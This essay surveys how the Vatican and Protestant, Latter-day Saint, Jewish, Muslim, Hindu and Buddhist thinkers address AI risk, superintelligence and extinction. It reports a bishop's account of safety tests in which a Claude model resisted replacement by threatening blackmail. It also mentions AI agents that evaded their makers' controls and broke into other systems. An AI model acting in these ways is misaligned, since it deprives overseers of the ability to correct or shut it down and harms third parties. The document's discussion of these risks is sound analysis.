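In August, *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) reported that religious disarmament groups were also renewing their calls for disarmament as AI complicated the nuclear threat. These groups see AI as strengthening an existing case for abolishing nuclear weapons, which the laureates also demanded. A treaty limited to AI would leave the weapons in place, and even that treaty has poor prospects. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and in May governments reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty again failed to agree on a final document.

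## What the Vatican says about catastrophic risk

The Church's fullest teaching on AI is in two documents, the Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025, under Pope Francis) and Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). The note discusses AGI, superintelligence and the possible end of humanity. The encyclical has more authority but mentions none of the three, although Leo asks for slower development and attacks a few companies' power over AI. The joint calls are not Catholic teaching, even though priests signed some of them and the Nobel laureates met on Vatican property.

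### AGI in *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote the note, especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Many of its 117 paragraphs deal with issues those readers face, such as chatbots in schools, deepfakes and surveillance.

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses AGI early, in paragraph 9. It defines AGI much as researchers do, as a single system that can perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It notes that some people expect AGI to become a superintelligence or to help humans live far longer. Others fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could "one day eclipse the human person", and still others would welcome that. The document doesn't endorse any of these views.

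*Antiqua et Nova* is much more definite about the word "intelligence". Researchers usually judge an AI system by what it can do. The best-known example is the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. *Antiqua et Nova* objects that this measures only certain outputs. It follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth that reasoning starts from. It holds that both belong to a whole person, who has a body, a history, relationships and a capacity to know God. Paragraph 12 concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

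This claim is about what AI is, so better performance can't refute it. On this account, a model that proved a theorem no human could prove would still only be performing a task. But the drafters also made some factual claims that are now outdated. They described existing systems as "narrow", each designed for a specific job. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that covered the encyclical also reported that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, had produced the first proofs for another open problem.

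Whether machines think also matters less to the risk of losing control of them than it might seem. A system that plans ahead, gathers resources and prevents people from switching it off is dangerous because of what it does, and it could do all this without insight, a conscience or a soul.

The Vatican partly accepted this point in paragraph 45, warning that as models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". But it also wrote there that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Many alignment researchers would dispute that, because a model can learn in training to pursue a goal nobody assigned.

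The disagreement over where an AI's goals come from affects the remedy. If they always come from people, the main task is to choose good goals and hold the people who choose them responsible, and the Vatican asks for accountability at every stage. If training can produce goals that nobody chose, even a conscientious developer could lose control, and knowing whom to blame would not help much.

### Existential risk in a passage about war

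*Antiqua et Nova* discusses existential risk in paragraph 101, in its section on warfare. Just before that, it argues that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and could begin an arms race that escapes human oversight. It also repeats Francis's demand for a ban on their use, because a machine has no capacity for moral judgement.

*Antiqua et Nova* says it is "a small step" from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It adds that some AI researchers worry the technology could act in ways that threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself", and that this danger "demands serious attention". This wording covers both catastrophic and extinction risk, and it is stronger than anything in the Southern Baptist resolution or the Rome Call.

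*Antiqua et Nova*, however, raises extinction in its discussion of weapons. Safety researchers more often start with a general-purpose system that nobody built as a weapon and that resists correction. Paragraph 101 could cover such a system, since it refers to technology that might "act" against human survival, but it doesn't describe one. The focus on war did allow the document to draw on existing Catholic teaching. In 1965, during the nuclear arms race, the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* called for people to think about war "with an entirely new attitude". *Antiqua et Nova* describes that call as "more urgent than ever".

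*Antiqua et Nova* says that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is misuse by people with malicious intentions. It argues that AI extends human power, and that although nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, past atrocities give clear warning of what people will do with it.

The historical record is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but a weaker reason to put it first. No past machine was more capable than the people who made it, so history offers no direct evidence about whether such a machine would be safe. A reader who accepts that AI's future capabilities are unpredictable might equally conclude that the unfamiliar danger needs more study.

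Supporters of a prohibition could make some use of paragraph 103, which says that to keep humanity from destroying itself, people must firmly oppose every use of technology that is "inherently" a threat to life and dignity. Someone who believes nobody could control a superintelligence would say that building one falls under this rule. Dean Ball, who thinks researchers should be able to build and test parts of one under restrictions, would presumably deny that the threat is inherent. The paragraph doesn't settle this, and the application it names is military.

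The Vatican's general advice about regulation fits ordinary technologies better than ones that could cause a catastrophe. According to paragraph 110, people can't always predict the effects of AI at the start, so everyone from families to international organisations should respond at their proper level as those effects become clearer. This follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which gives a problem to the smallest body that can deal with it.

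A school that regrets buying a chatbot can cancel the contract, so waiting to see the results does little harm. But if people get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, it would be too late to respond after seeing the results. Subsidiarity would still support an international agreement in that case, because no single school or country can restrain a worldwide race.

### An idol that can speak

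*Antiqua et Nova* mentions AGI again in paragraph 104, in a discussion of God. It notes that some scientists and futurists expect AGI to bring "unimaginable advancements", and that people are handing control of the world's resources to machines. It also warns that people who have drifted away from religion may look to AI for meaning.

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 105 that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols the Bible mocks for having mouths but being unable to talk, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. It also cites, without comment, a verse from the Book of Revelation in which the image of a beast speaks and those who refuse to worship it are killed. It argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, which would become "enslaved to its own work".

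This idol differs from the uncontrollable "digital god" that FLI had warned about at the Vatican three months earlier. The Vatican calls the idol a "pale reflection of humanity" and quotes a biblical passage in which any god a person makes is dead. On this account, the idol has no power of its own, and the harm comes from worshippers who give it authority it should not have.

The two warnings overlap. People who believe a machine is wiser than they are may let it make more and more of their decisions. If enough people do so, a society could lose the ability to direct its own affairs even if no machine seized power. American evangelicals expressed a similar fear in 2019, when they rejected giving AI governing authority. But a warning against idolatry does little to protect people from a system that can take control without being admired.

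### Babel, Jerusalem and the technocratic paradigm

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, on the treatment of industrial workers, became the starting point for modern Catholic teaching on the economy. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI in a tradition concerned with who owns a powerful technology and what they owe to everyone else.

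The pope published the 82-page letter on 25 May and presided over the presentation himself, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called unprecedented. He told the audience that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk," according to the USCCB.

Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible that differ in what people build and for whom. At Babel, people who share one language try to build a tower that reaches heaven and to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, people who have returned from exile repair the ruined city of Jerusalem, with families and trades each rebuilding a section of the wall, some of them opposite their own houses. Both groups are builders, so the contrast is not a rejection of technology, and the Center for AI Safety noted that Leo does not object to AI itself.

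The contrast leads to Leo's main target, which Francis called the technocratic paradigm. This is the view that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. The Vatican had warned in paragraph 54 of the note that people who think this way set human dignity aside for efficiency, as if goodness and truth flowed automatically from technological and economic power. Leo thinks the desire for power and efficiency drives much of AI development, at the expense of human dignity.

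Leo's criticism is about why companies build AI, rather than the ways AI could fail. An engineer may treat a dangerous model as a fault and look for a technical fix. Even if the fix worked, Leo's criticism would still apply because the company would keep building for the same reasons.

### What Leo asks for

In paragraph 98 of the encyclical, Leo comes close to the safety researchers' argument when he admits that much about how AI works remains unknown. The 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* made a similar point about neural networks, mainly because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision that nobody can reconstruct. The same ignorance is a premise of the argument about loss of control. If developers can't see why a model behaves well, they can't be confident that it will still do so when it is more powerful or in an unfamiliar situation. Leo accepts the premise but does not go on to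 consider superintelligence.

In paragraph 106 he argues for a slower pace. A delay would be useful whichever danger someone fears most, because it would give researchers time to understand their models, legislators time to write laws, and workers time to prepare for new jobs.

The slower pace in paragraph 106 is much less restrictive than the conditional ban on superintelligence that Benanti's group had asked Leo to support. A company that followed the paragraph could still build superintelligence, only later. The "coordinated slowdown" in the Rome Declaration, issued two months after the encyclical, is closer to Leo's position, but the declaration represents only its signers' views and has no authority as papal teaching.

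In paragraph 107, on alignment, Leo doubts that giving an AI system good values is enough if only a few people choose them. This is a political objection about whose values a system should have, and it doesn't address the technical work of making the system follow them. Even if a company did that work perfectly, the political problem would be just as bad, because a reliable system would carry out the wishes of a handful of executives everywhere it operated. The Center for AI Safety noted that Leo therefore wants many people to join the discussion of AI's moral values.

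Even if an assembly representing all of humanity agreed on excellent values, developers might still not know how to make a system follow them. Leo persuasively objects to developers who treat alignment as a purely technical matter, but public participation can't replace the technical work.

Newspapers paid most attention to Leo's call to "disarm" AI, which he explains in paragraph 110. He opposes leaving lethal decisions to machines, but his call extends beyond weapons. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* explains "disarm" as giving up the "mentality of domination" in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power.

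If AI developers and states all stopped trying to dominate, they would have no reason to race. But a government can't inspect a rival's mentality, so a state that disarmed in Leo's sense would need some evidence that its rivals had done the same. A verified treaty is meant to provide that evidence.

In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo criticises transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and perhaps death. The Vatican had already set out much of the theology behind this criticism. According to paragraph 16 of the note, body and soul form a single nature, which gives Catholics reason to deny that a mind copied onto a computer would be the same person. The note also states, in paragraph 34, that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements.

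The principle that human worth doesn't depend on ability matters for extinction, even though Leo doesn't use the word. Some people would welcome a future in which more capable machines took humanity's place, and they might accept the end of the human species as a result. If the principle is right, a machine's superior intelligence doesn't justify replacing anyone with it.

### Why the words are missing

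The Center for AI Safety noted that the encyclical does not explicitly mention extinction risks. It added that some readers had pointed out the absence of AGI, superintelligence and any existential threat from AI. Leo also does not mention biological weapons, one of the most discussed ways a malicious person could cause mass death with AI's help.

He had had the chance to learn about these subjects. The Vatican's own note contained the terms, and some of the world's best-known AI researchers had addressed an appeal about superintelligence to him eight months earlier. Companies may have applied pressure, since Google, Meta and Amazon sent representatives to the Vatican in April. But an effective lobbyist would probably have tried first to remove the passages on slower development and corporate power, which stayed in.

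A more likely reason is that the Vatican distrusts speculation. In *Antiqua et Nova*, it had already described AGI as "hypothetical" and the gravest dangers as "theoretical". Some reviewers were glad that Leo avoided predictions. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) has a critical headline, but the reviewer called the encyclical "extremely sensible" and approved of its denial that AI has intelligence in the human sense. The reviewer also borrowed the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire warnings about a technology that serve as publicity for it. For example, an executive who warns that his product will put everyone out of work is also telling investors how powerful it is.

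The charge has some force against executives, but much less against Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They made their reputations as academics and asked Leo for a legal ban, which seems an unlikely way to sell AI. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it has a selfish motive. Field (2026) also thought there were good reasons to leave superintelligence out, in *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*, a report for the technology site The Verge.

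Another possible reason is that Leo does not believe machines can think, and so finds a superintelligence hard to take seriously. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 note takes the same view of machines and still discusses AGI, diminishing control and the survival of humanity.

Leo's choice of emphasis was most likely deliberate. An encyclical is supposed to guide Catholics for decades, as *Rerum Novarum* has done, and a pope who built one on a disputed forecast could look foolish if the forecast failed. Principles about work, dignity and power don't depend on when AGI arrives. Leo may also have thought that bishops and parish priests could teach those principles without mastering a technical debate. But if the worried researchers are right, Catholics who relied on the encyclical alone would have had no warning of the worst danger.

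### Whether power is the root of the danger

The critics who care most about advanced AI regard the omission as a serious failure. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* complains that Leo ignores that AI companies see themselves as developing a new species as well as tools. The reviewer didn't expect him to argue for the welfare of AI systems, but did expect some thought about what people should do, in Ball's words, "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet". *Antiqua et Nova* had used the same verb, "eclipse", in reporting this fear. The reviewer found Leo's language soft compared with that of *Antiqua et Nova* and of Benanti, who had written in Transformer that superintelligence must not go ahead "without sufficient oversight".

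In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom called Leo's defence of paid work superficial, because Leo never properly considers whether society should still revolve around wages once technology can free people from them. Haggstrom would readily forgive this for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies and reckless accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. He thought the "worse flaw" was that Leo did not discuss misaligned superintelligence at all, though he added that this omission is common in writing on AI ethics.

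Ball and Haggstrom would probably disagree about much else, but both wanted Leo to address AI surpassing human intelligence. Ball opposes the prohibition, so the criticism seems to be about more than support for a ban.

Engels made a conservative version of the complaint. In his essay *Magnifica Humanitas*, subtitled *The Encyclical That Almost Said No*, he called the letter brave and necessary but thought the Church had backed away from the most important question. His subtitle suggests that he wanted a firmer refusal.

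Leo's defenders see the danger differently. Just Tech judged that he had achieved his purpose by restating the risks of AI in terms of human dignity and the common good. On this view, his emphasis on power answers the critics. A superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it, and very few companies have the money and chips to try. Their leaders can decide to take the risk on everyone's behalf because nobody has the power to stop them. If the public could stop them, it might prevent both an uncontrollable machine and an obedient one that serves a few owners. *Antiqua et Nova* supports this argument by treating only humans as moral agents (paragraph 39). A disaster caused by an AI system would then be the fault of the people who built or used it.

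This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the encyclical has no bearing on catastrophic risk, because it explains how the danger might arise and identifies people whom a law could restrain. But it doesn't show that shared power would be enough. A public body could make the same technical mistake as a private company, and a parliament's approval wouldn't make an uncontrollable machine any safer.

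Spreading power can also make misuse more likely. Three companies with models that could help design a pathogen are easier to supervise than three hundred. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would need inspectors with authority over every large computing facility, which would itself be a new concentration of power. Leo's request for a slower pace avoids this conflict better than his criticism of monopolies does, because a delay reduces the pressure on developers without giving dangerous systems to more people.

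The Vatican also has a study group on AI, where officials could take up the risk of extinction, which Leo's encyclical does not discuss. They could build on the earlier note *Antiqua et Nova*, which still stands. A Catholic who wants to raise extinction with a bishop can cite paragraph 101 of the note, which says the danger demands serious attention. The bishop may respond with paragraph 102, which calls malicious misuse of AI a more immediate concern.

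## Protestant, Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist views

Outside the Catholic Church, official religious bodies have written about AI mainly in connection with ministry, work, war and inequality. The plainest warnings about losing control of AI have come from individuals speaking only for themselves, such as an English bishop and a Hindu leader. Few writers mention extinction, and the one who does so most bluntly also recommends optimism.

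### American Protestants

Southern Baptist leaders published the Brentwood Statement in June 2026. Lifeway Christian Resources, the denomination's publishing house, had invited pastors, professors and representatives of every national Southern Baptist entity to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to help write it. Jason Thacker, who teaches ethics at Southern Seminary, was the main drafter, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). The presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported it. Lifeway offered the statement to churches as a resource, so it has less formal standing than the resolution that messengers adopted in 2023.

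Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) advises ministers to be open about using AI, check what it produces, protect church members' private information and never let it replace counselling. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. It says that "God is in control of all things, including the development of AI", so nothing people create will surprise him. God could foresee terrible harm and still let people do it to themselves, so this is not a promise of safety.

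Albert Mohler, one of the seminary presidents, had already signed a more political text than the handbook for ministers. "A Future for the Family", published in the magazine First Things in 2025, urged Americans to take back control of technological innovation and to guard the human body, childhood and the family, Jones reported.

Mainline Protestants, who belong to older and generally more liberal denominations, talked more openly about catastrophe at a four-day summit in Nashville that August. The summit brought together the Episcopal Church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the United Methodist Church. Deseret News put their combined membership at 12 million, though only 165 people attended in person and another 402 followed online.

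Mariann Budde, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, said that if "all hell does break loose in four weeks or four years", such moments are what faith is for, according to UM News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI*. She was describing how Christians should face a disaster, not predicting one. She didn't treat faith as a reason to wait, and said, thinking of her grandchildren, that she would rather carry the burden herself than leave it to them.

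The most detailed account of the danger came from an organisation that did not allow reporters to attend its session or name it. According to a summary that the summit's leaders provided, the risks "are not speculative or science fictional". They include cyberattacks, and biological research tools that could speed up cures but also make weapons easier to build. The summary also says that systems that "can misjudge their own situation" are difficult to evaluate. Safety researchers share these concerns, but without the organisation's name, nobody outside the room can judge its expertise or interests.

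Other speakers objected to AI for reasons that don't depend on predicting catastrophe. Chebon Kernell, who directs the United Methodists' Native American Comprehensive Plan, denied that the AI revolution is inevitable and pointed to growing opposition to data centres, some of which companies want to build on Native American land. But his denomination had published an online guide describing AI as "here to stay", according to Episcopal News Service's *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference* (2025). Jace Martinez, a Lutheran, wanted churches to protect "holy inefficiency", the slow questioning and conversation through which he believes God forms people.

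Neither UM News nor Deseret News reported a joint statement from the summit. Official texts may follow, because the Lutherans' national assembly has ordered churchwide resources on AI, the Presbyterians' national assembly has adopted a resolution, and the Episcopalians have set up a task force.

Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, published *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026. He recalled that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of God to justify their power. The Book of Genesis gives that royal dignity to everyone, including slaves. Kim concluded that AI needs a "pro-human worldview" to guide it and that markets alone won't protect children, truth or human dignity. His association represents many evangelical denominations, but the article does not commit them to his views.

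Kim added that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". Nine months earlier, he had supported a prohibition on superintelligence, which would be a brake. The two positions are consistent if he wants guardrails for ordinary AI and a prohibition only for the most dangerous kind, but the slogan alone gives legislators no reason to prohibit anything.

John Dyer, a professor at Dallas Theological Seminary, bases an argument for safety engineering on a law in Deuteronomy. The law, which Dyer (2026) cites in *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology*, requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet, or low wall, around its flat roof. A builder who doesn't is guilty if somebody falls. Dyer infers that responsibility for safety belongs first to the few companies with the power to build AI, rather than to their users. He adds that being able to put up a taller building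 doesn't oblige anyone to do so, especially if it can't be made both useful and safe.

Dyer wrote after AI agents had evaded their makers' controls and broken into other companies' systems, and he doubted that the public could still trust developers to build their own parapets. His argument gives Protestants a reason to support outside regulation even if they don't believe in superintelligence. It is less helpful in deciding what the regulations should contain, because Ball's objection to the comparison with aviation also applies to parapets. Builders in ancient Israel knew exactly how people fall off roofs, but the ways AI could cause harm are less well understood.

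### The World Council of Churches and the Church of England

The World Council of Churches has a wider constituency than any American denomination, with 356 member churches and more than 580 million Christians. In February 2026 it held an online panel on AGI, which more than 200 people attended. According to *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (World Council of Churches, 2026), Kenneth Mtata, one of the council's programme directors, recalled that church leaders had discussed the disruptive effects of machines in Stockholm in 1925. He said that technological power without moral responsibility "could threaten the whole human civilization". Antje Jackelén said that theologians should in principle welcome technology that relieves suffering, but should ask who gains from it in the short and long run.

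The panel did not commit any church to anything, and the council's more formal work has focused on other dangers. Forty-five church leaders, theologians and academics met in South Korea in August 2025 under the council and five international Christian bodies. They issued a communiqué calling for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's role in deepening global inequality, according to the World Council of Churches' *Náboženská společenství se shodla na naléhavé výzvě přesměrovat AI* (2025), a press release that a Czech news site republished.

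Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, who moderates the council's central committee, offered ten theses on AI in June 2026. He warned that data corporations had become like monopolies and that rules were developing more slowly than the technology (World Council of Churches, *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence*, 2026). That month the council also signed a civil society statement against AI in military targeting. Independent Catholic News quoted its signers as saying that AI was making warfare "more violent, dehumanizing, and destructive", and that their concerns went beyond malfunctions. The council thus takes the risk of mass death seriously, but mainly as a result of the military use of AI.

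The difference between official and personal statements is especially clear in the Church of England. The General Synod, the church's legislature, overwhelmingly approved a motion in February 2024 affirming the "dignity and value of purposeful work" as AI transforms jobs (Church of England, 2024). Some of the church's bishops sit in the House of Lords, where they speak as individuals. On 29 January 2026, the Bishop of Hereford asked the government there to pursue an international moratorium on superintelligence.

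In Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026), the bishop made the most direct argument about loss of control of any Protestant leader mentioned here. He welcomed focused tools, such as those for medical diagnosis, but distinguished them from a system that can set its own goals and act independently. He argued that good decisions need wisdom, love and discussion with others as well as intelligence, and that "actions flowing from intelligence alone can be very bad ones indeed". He supported this with a line about great minds being capable of great vices, which he credited to Thomas Aquinas, though it comes from Descartes.

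The bishop also told the Lords that early examples of "super AI" had tried to preserve themselves, even by threatening to blackmail their programmers. He was probably thinking of safety tests in which Anthropic put one of its Claude models in a fictional office and let it learn that it would be replaced. That model was far from a superintelligence, but its behaviour supports his point that a capable system may resist being switched off.

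The bishop wanted the moratorium to last until developers could build these virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. Engineers might solve the shutdown problem, but building in the virtues may be impossible, because many Christians hold that no machine can love. On that view, he was asking for a permanent ban, which is more than the Statement on Superintelligence had demanded.

The Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, took a milder line when she led a Lords debate on AI in June. Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of Canterbury leads debate on impact of AI on human relationships* (2026) records her concern about young people without jobs, chatbots that role-play child abuse, and disinformation that leaves people unable to believe anything. She said that "uninventing AI is not an option" and asked for development "at a human pace", but did not mention superintelligence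 or extinction. In July the Bishop of Oxford argued that governments must remain sovereign over AI, as Mbah reported in *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop*. He was concerned about technology companies taking control, whereas the Bishop of Hereford had been worried about AI itself.

### Latter-day Saint teaching

Gerrit Gong is the most prominent Latter-day Saint speaker on AI. As one of the church's twelve apostles, he has far more authority among its members than a bishop has among Anglicans, though a single apostle's speech does not establish doctrine. He grew up in Silicon Valley, where his father worked on early AI systems.

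In a July 2025 address in Istanbul to Religions for Peace, a multifaith organisation, Gong proposed that believers help society understand that AI is not and cannot be God, use it deliberately for good, and support AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. He also objected to leaving AI's moral compass to its developers, and warned that power held by "a relative few challenges the common good", especially when some of them "think they know best for all society". Leo made a similar argument in his encyclical ten months later.

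In line with Gong's concern about false gods, the church advises its leaders not to use AI to write talks or create images of deity. Gong told Deseret News that AI can't replace revelation, and that AI is always in some way artificial while "deity is never artificial". He is hopeful about other uses, such as translating for congregations in 125 languages and building a family tree of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

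Participants at the November 2025 meeting in Salt Lake City discussed how Latter-day Saints might understand and respond to the risks of AI within their theology, according to the Future of Life Institute. The historian Terryl Givens and Kim B. Clark, a former dean of Harvard Business School, spoke alongside Gong. The institute's account mentions no declaration, so the meeting shows that senior members want to discuss these risks but does not establish what the church believes about them.

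### A Jewish comparison between God and AI developers

David Zvi Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, has considered alignment more closely than most religious writers. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) compares developers to God. Both make something in their own image and then fear that it will "go off the rails" because its instructions aren't clear enough. He writes that what developers call the alignment problem, Jews call "all of history". The Hebrew Bible is full of people who struggle to do right long after God has told them how, and Kalman concludes that no code is perfect. He hopes the comparison will fill developers with "real trepidation".

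Comparing an AI that defies its developers to creatures that disobey God may understate the danger. In the Bible, God remains more powerful than his creatures and can correct, punish or forgive them, but a superintelligence would be more powerful than its developers. Still, the comparison can help religious readers understand why even good instructions from a conscientious maker might fail.

Kalman also differs from most Christian writers on the image of God. Southern Baptists use the idea to deny that any AI is a person, however humanlike. As Kalman understands it, Jewish thought also gives weight to what people perceive as human and allows degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He therefore thinks people should seriously consider some level of personhood for machines that present themselves as people. Otherwise, he fears, people will think less of human abilities once a machine can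 match them. He admits that his approach could demean people with disabilities, so he keeps biological humanity as a second ground for human worth.

The December 2026 statement against AI personhood, whose signers included Jewish leaders, used the same worry about disability to reach the opposite conclusion. Judaism has no central authority to settle the matter, and Kalman doesn't claim that his view is the Jewish one.

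On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kalman discussed kosher supervision as a model for certifying AI (Kalman 2026). Kosher agencies inspect a factory and let the manufacturer print their symbol on its food, so shoppers don't have to trust the manufacturer's word. AI auditors could do something similar, although kosher inspectors have the advantage of detailed, long-established rules.

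Many rabbis have more immediate questions. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports discussions about whether they may use AI to write sermons and whether a chatbot can serve as a *havruta*, a partner for studying sacred Jewish texts. Kalman argued strongly against AI sermons.

### Muslim arguments and the Abuja communiqué

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, objects to the assumption that AI is inevitable. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), he argues that anyone who asks what a good future with AI would look like has already half accepted it. He says individuals and whole communities should be able to refuse AI without being disadvantaged.

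He bases this on two stories from the Qur'an. In the first, Pharaoh's sorcerers keep the tyrant in power by making staffs and ropes look like living snakes. Chaudhary compares AI engineers to the sorcerers because they make lifeless objects seem to have minds and hide the computers and human labour behind the trick. In the second, al-Samiri persuades the people of Moses to melt down their gold and worship a calf that seems to low. Chaudhary likens the gold to humanity's art and writing, which companies melt down to train their models.

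Chaudhary treats AGI as a fantasy and AI systems as hollow, so he fears the people who would rule through them. A right to refuse AI would protect a worker or a school from an unwanted system, but it would not protect a person who refused AI from a disease that someone else had used AI to design. Only the collective refusal he also mentions would help against that kind of danger, and on a large enough scale it would amount to a ban.

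Muslim scholars have also begun to apply *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, which can produce rules as well as warnings. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build an ethical framework for developing and using AI. The paper, published by the Yaqeen Institute, a research organisation, starts from the AI that is already part of everyday life.

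*Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, by two lecturers at Nigerian universities, starts from the oneness of God and the traditional aims of Islamic law, which are to protect faith, life, intellect, offspring and wealth. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy all five, so this framework could easily support a case for reducing the risk of human extinction.

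In *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, Engels found no unified Islamic doctrine on AI and attributed this to religious and political divisions among Muslims. He did find that international legal institutions, national religious authorities and universities were working on the subject.

The Abuja communiqué of November 2024 has more institutional backing than the essays, because leaders of national Christian and Muslim bodies agreed on it. Their agreement gives it some political weight in Nigeria, where the population is split fairly evenly between the two religions. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the agreement doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. According to Jones, a coalition of Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders has since been building a movement around ideas similar to Gong's.

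### Hindu and Buddhist arguments about freedom

Chinmay Pandya, who hosted the Haridwar meeting, comes closer to the researchers' fear of losing control. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Pandya, 2024), he worries most that algorithms written by AI will come to control everything. He thinks people are slowly becoming irrelevant and losing their sense of purpose. His Hindu movement claims 100 million members, but he wrote the essay under his own name.

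Pandya's reasons are religious. In his account of Hinduism, people grow spiritually and eventually reach liberation by making free choices and bearing the karmic responsibility for them. A machine that made those choices for them would take away that opportunity, even if it always chose well. Pandya would therefore have grounds to object even to a superintelligence that governed kindly, an outcome that would relieve most safety researchers.

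Another Hindu writer, Katir (2026), is the most explicit about extinction. *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, an opinion piece for the magazine Hinduism Today, acknowledges that malicious programming or misuse could cause "the annihilation of all mankind". Katir still thinks Hindus should be optimistic, because they believe in God and in a divine purpose in life. But a divine purpose guarantees a good outcome only if it includes humanity's survival. Pandya also ends hopefully, but he treats dark times as a call to action and AI as an occasion for different nations and religions to work together.

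Peter Hershock, a Buddhist philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, argues that solving the alignment problem, by which he means ensuring that AI systems deliver what their designers and users want, would not be enough. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), he contrasts this problem with an "alignment predicament", in which human values conflict and AI amplifies those conflicts while it learns to predict and shape what people want. An obedient AI could therefore make things worse by giving people more of what they already crave.

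In Hershock's account, a digital platform captures a person's attention, which reveals what matters to them. The platform then arranges their choices to keep them engaged, which strengthens their habits and cravings and produces more data for the platform. In Buddhist teaching, a person's values and intentions shape the life they go on to experience. Changing those values and intentions begins with control over one's own attention, and someone who loses that control can no longer tell a choice from a compulsion.

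Hershock calls this threat to human freedom an "existential risk", although human survival isn't at stake. His argument rests on technology that already exists, so doubts about AGI don't weaken it. The abstract of his talk *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?* also describes the existential risks of artificial superintelligence as undeniable.

### Shared concerns and missing voices

The Christian and Jewish authors usually begin with the image of God, while Pandya and Hershock begin with a person's freedom to choose. Both starting points lead them to worry about work and about machines that take over human relationships. Chaudhary and Gong are as concerned about idolatry as the Vatican is, and Mullally and Kim emphasize children. These concerns would remain if AI progress stopped tomorrow, which helps explain why they appear much more often than extinction does.

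Kalman writes that everyone already agrees AI should not exploit the vulnerable, so a religion that only repeats such positions makes no enemies but may get "lost in a sea of nodding heads". The Bishop of Hereford's moratorium and Kalman's own openness to AI personhood are much easier to disagree with, and neither is the official position of a religious body.

The religious press, at least, is starting to pay more attention to the risk of human extinction. *AI takeover*, a September 2026 report in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, directly raises the question of whether AI could end humanity. It appeared soon after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

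The debate in English is still largely American and Christian. The Future of Life Institute's essays broaden it more by religion than by geography. Of Kalman, Chaudhary, Hershock, Dyer and Pandya, only Pandya works outside the United States and Britain. No Hindu or Buddhist body has issued a text comparable to the Vatican's note, and English-speaking readers encounter Hindu and Buddhist thought on AI mostly through individual essayists. Muslim institutions are more active than the English-language debate suggests, but the scholars with the most influence on ordinary Muslims often write in Arabic, Urdu or Indonesian, which few of the Western officials and developers who consult religious leaders can read.

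## Extinction, the end times and the word "doomer"

Many Christians who hear that AI could end the world already believe that God will end it. The two endings are easy to confuse, but extinction means history stops because nobody is left, while in an apocalypse God ends history for a purpose. "Doomer" is a political label that officials and investors apply to people with quite different views of the danger.

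### Two ways for history to end

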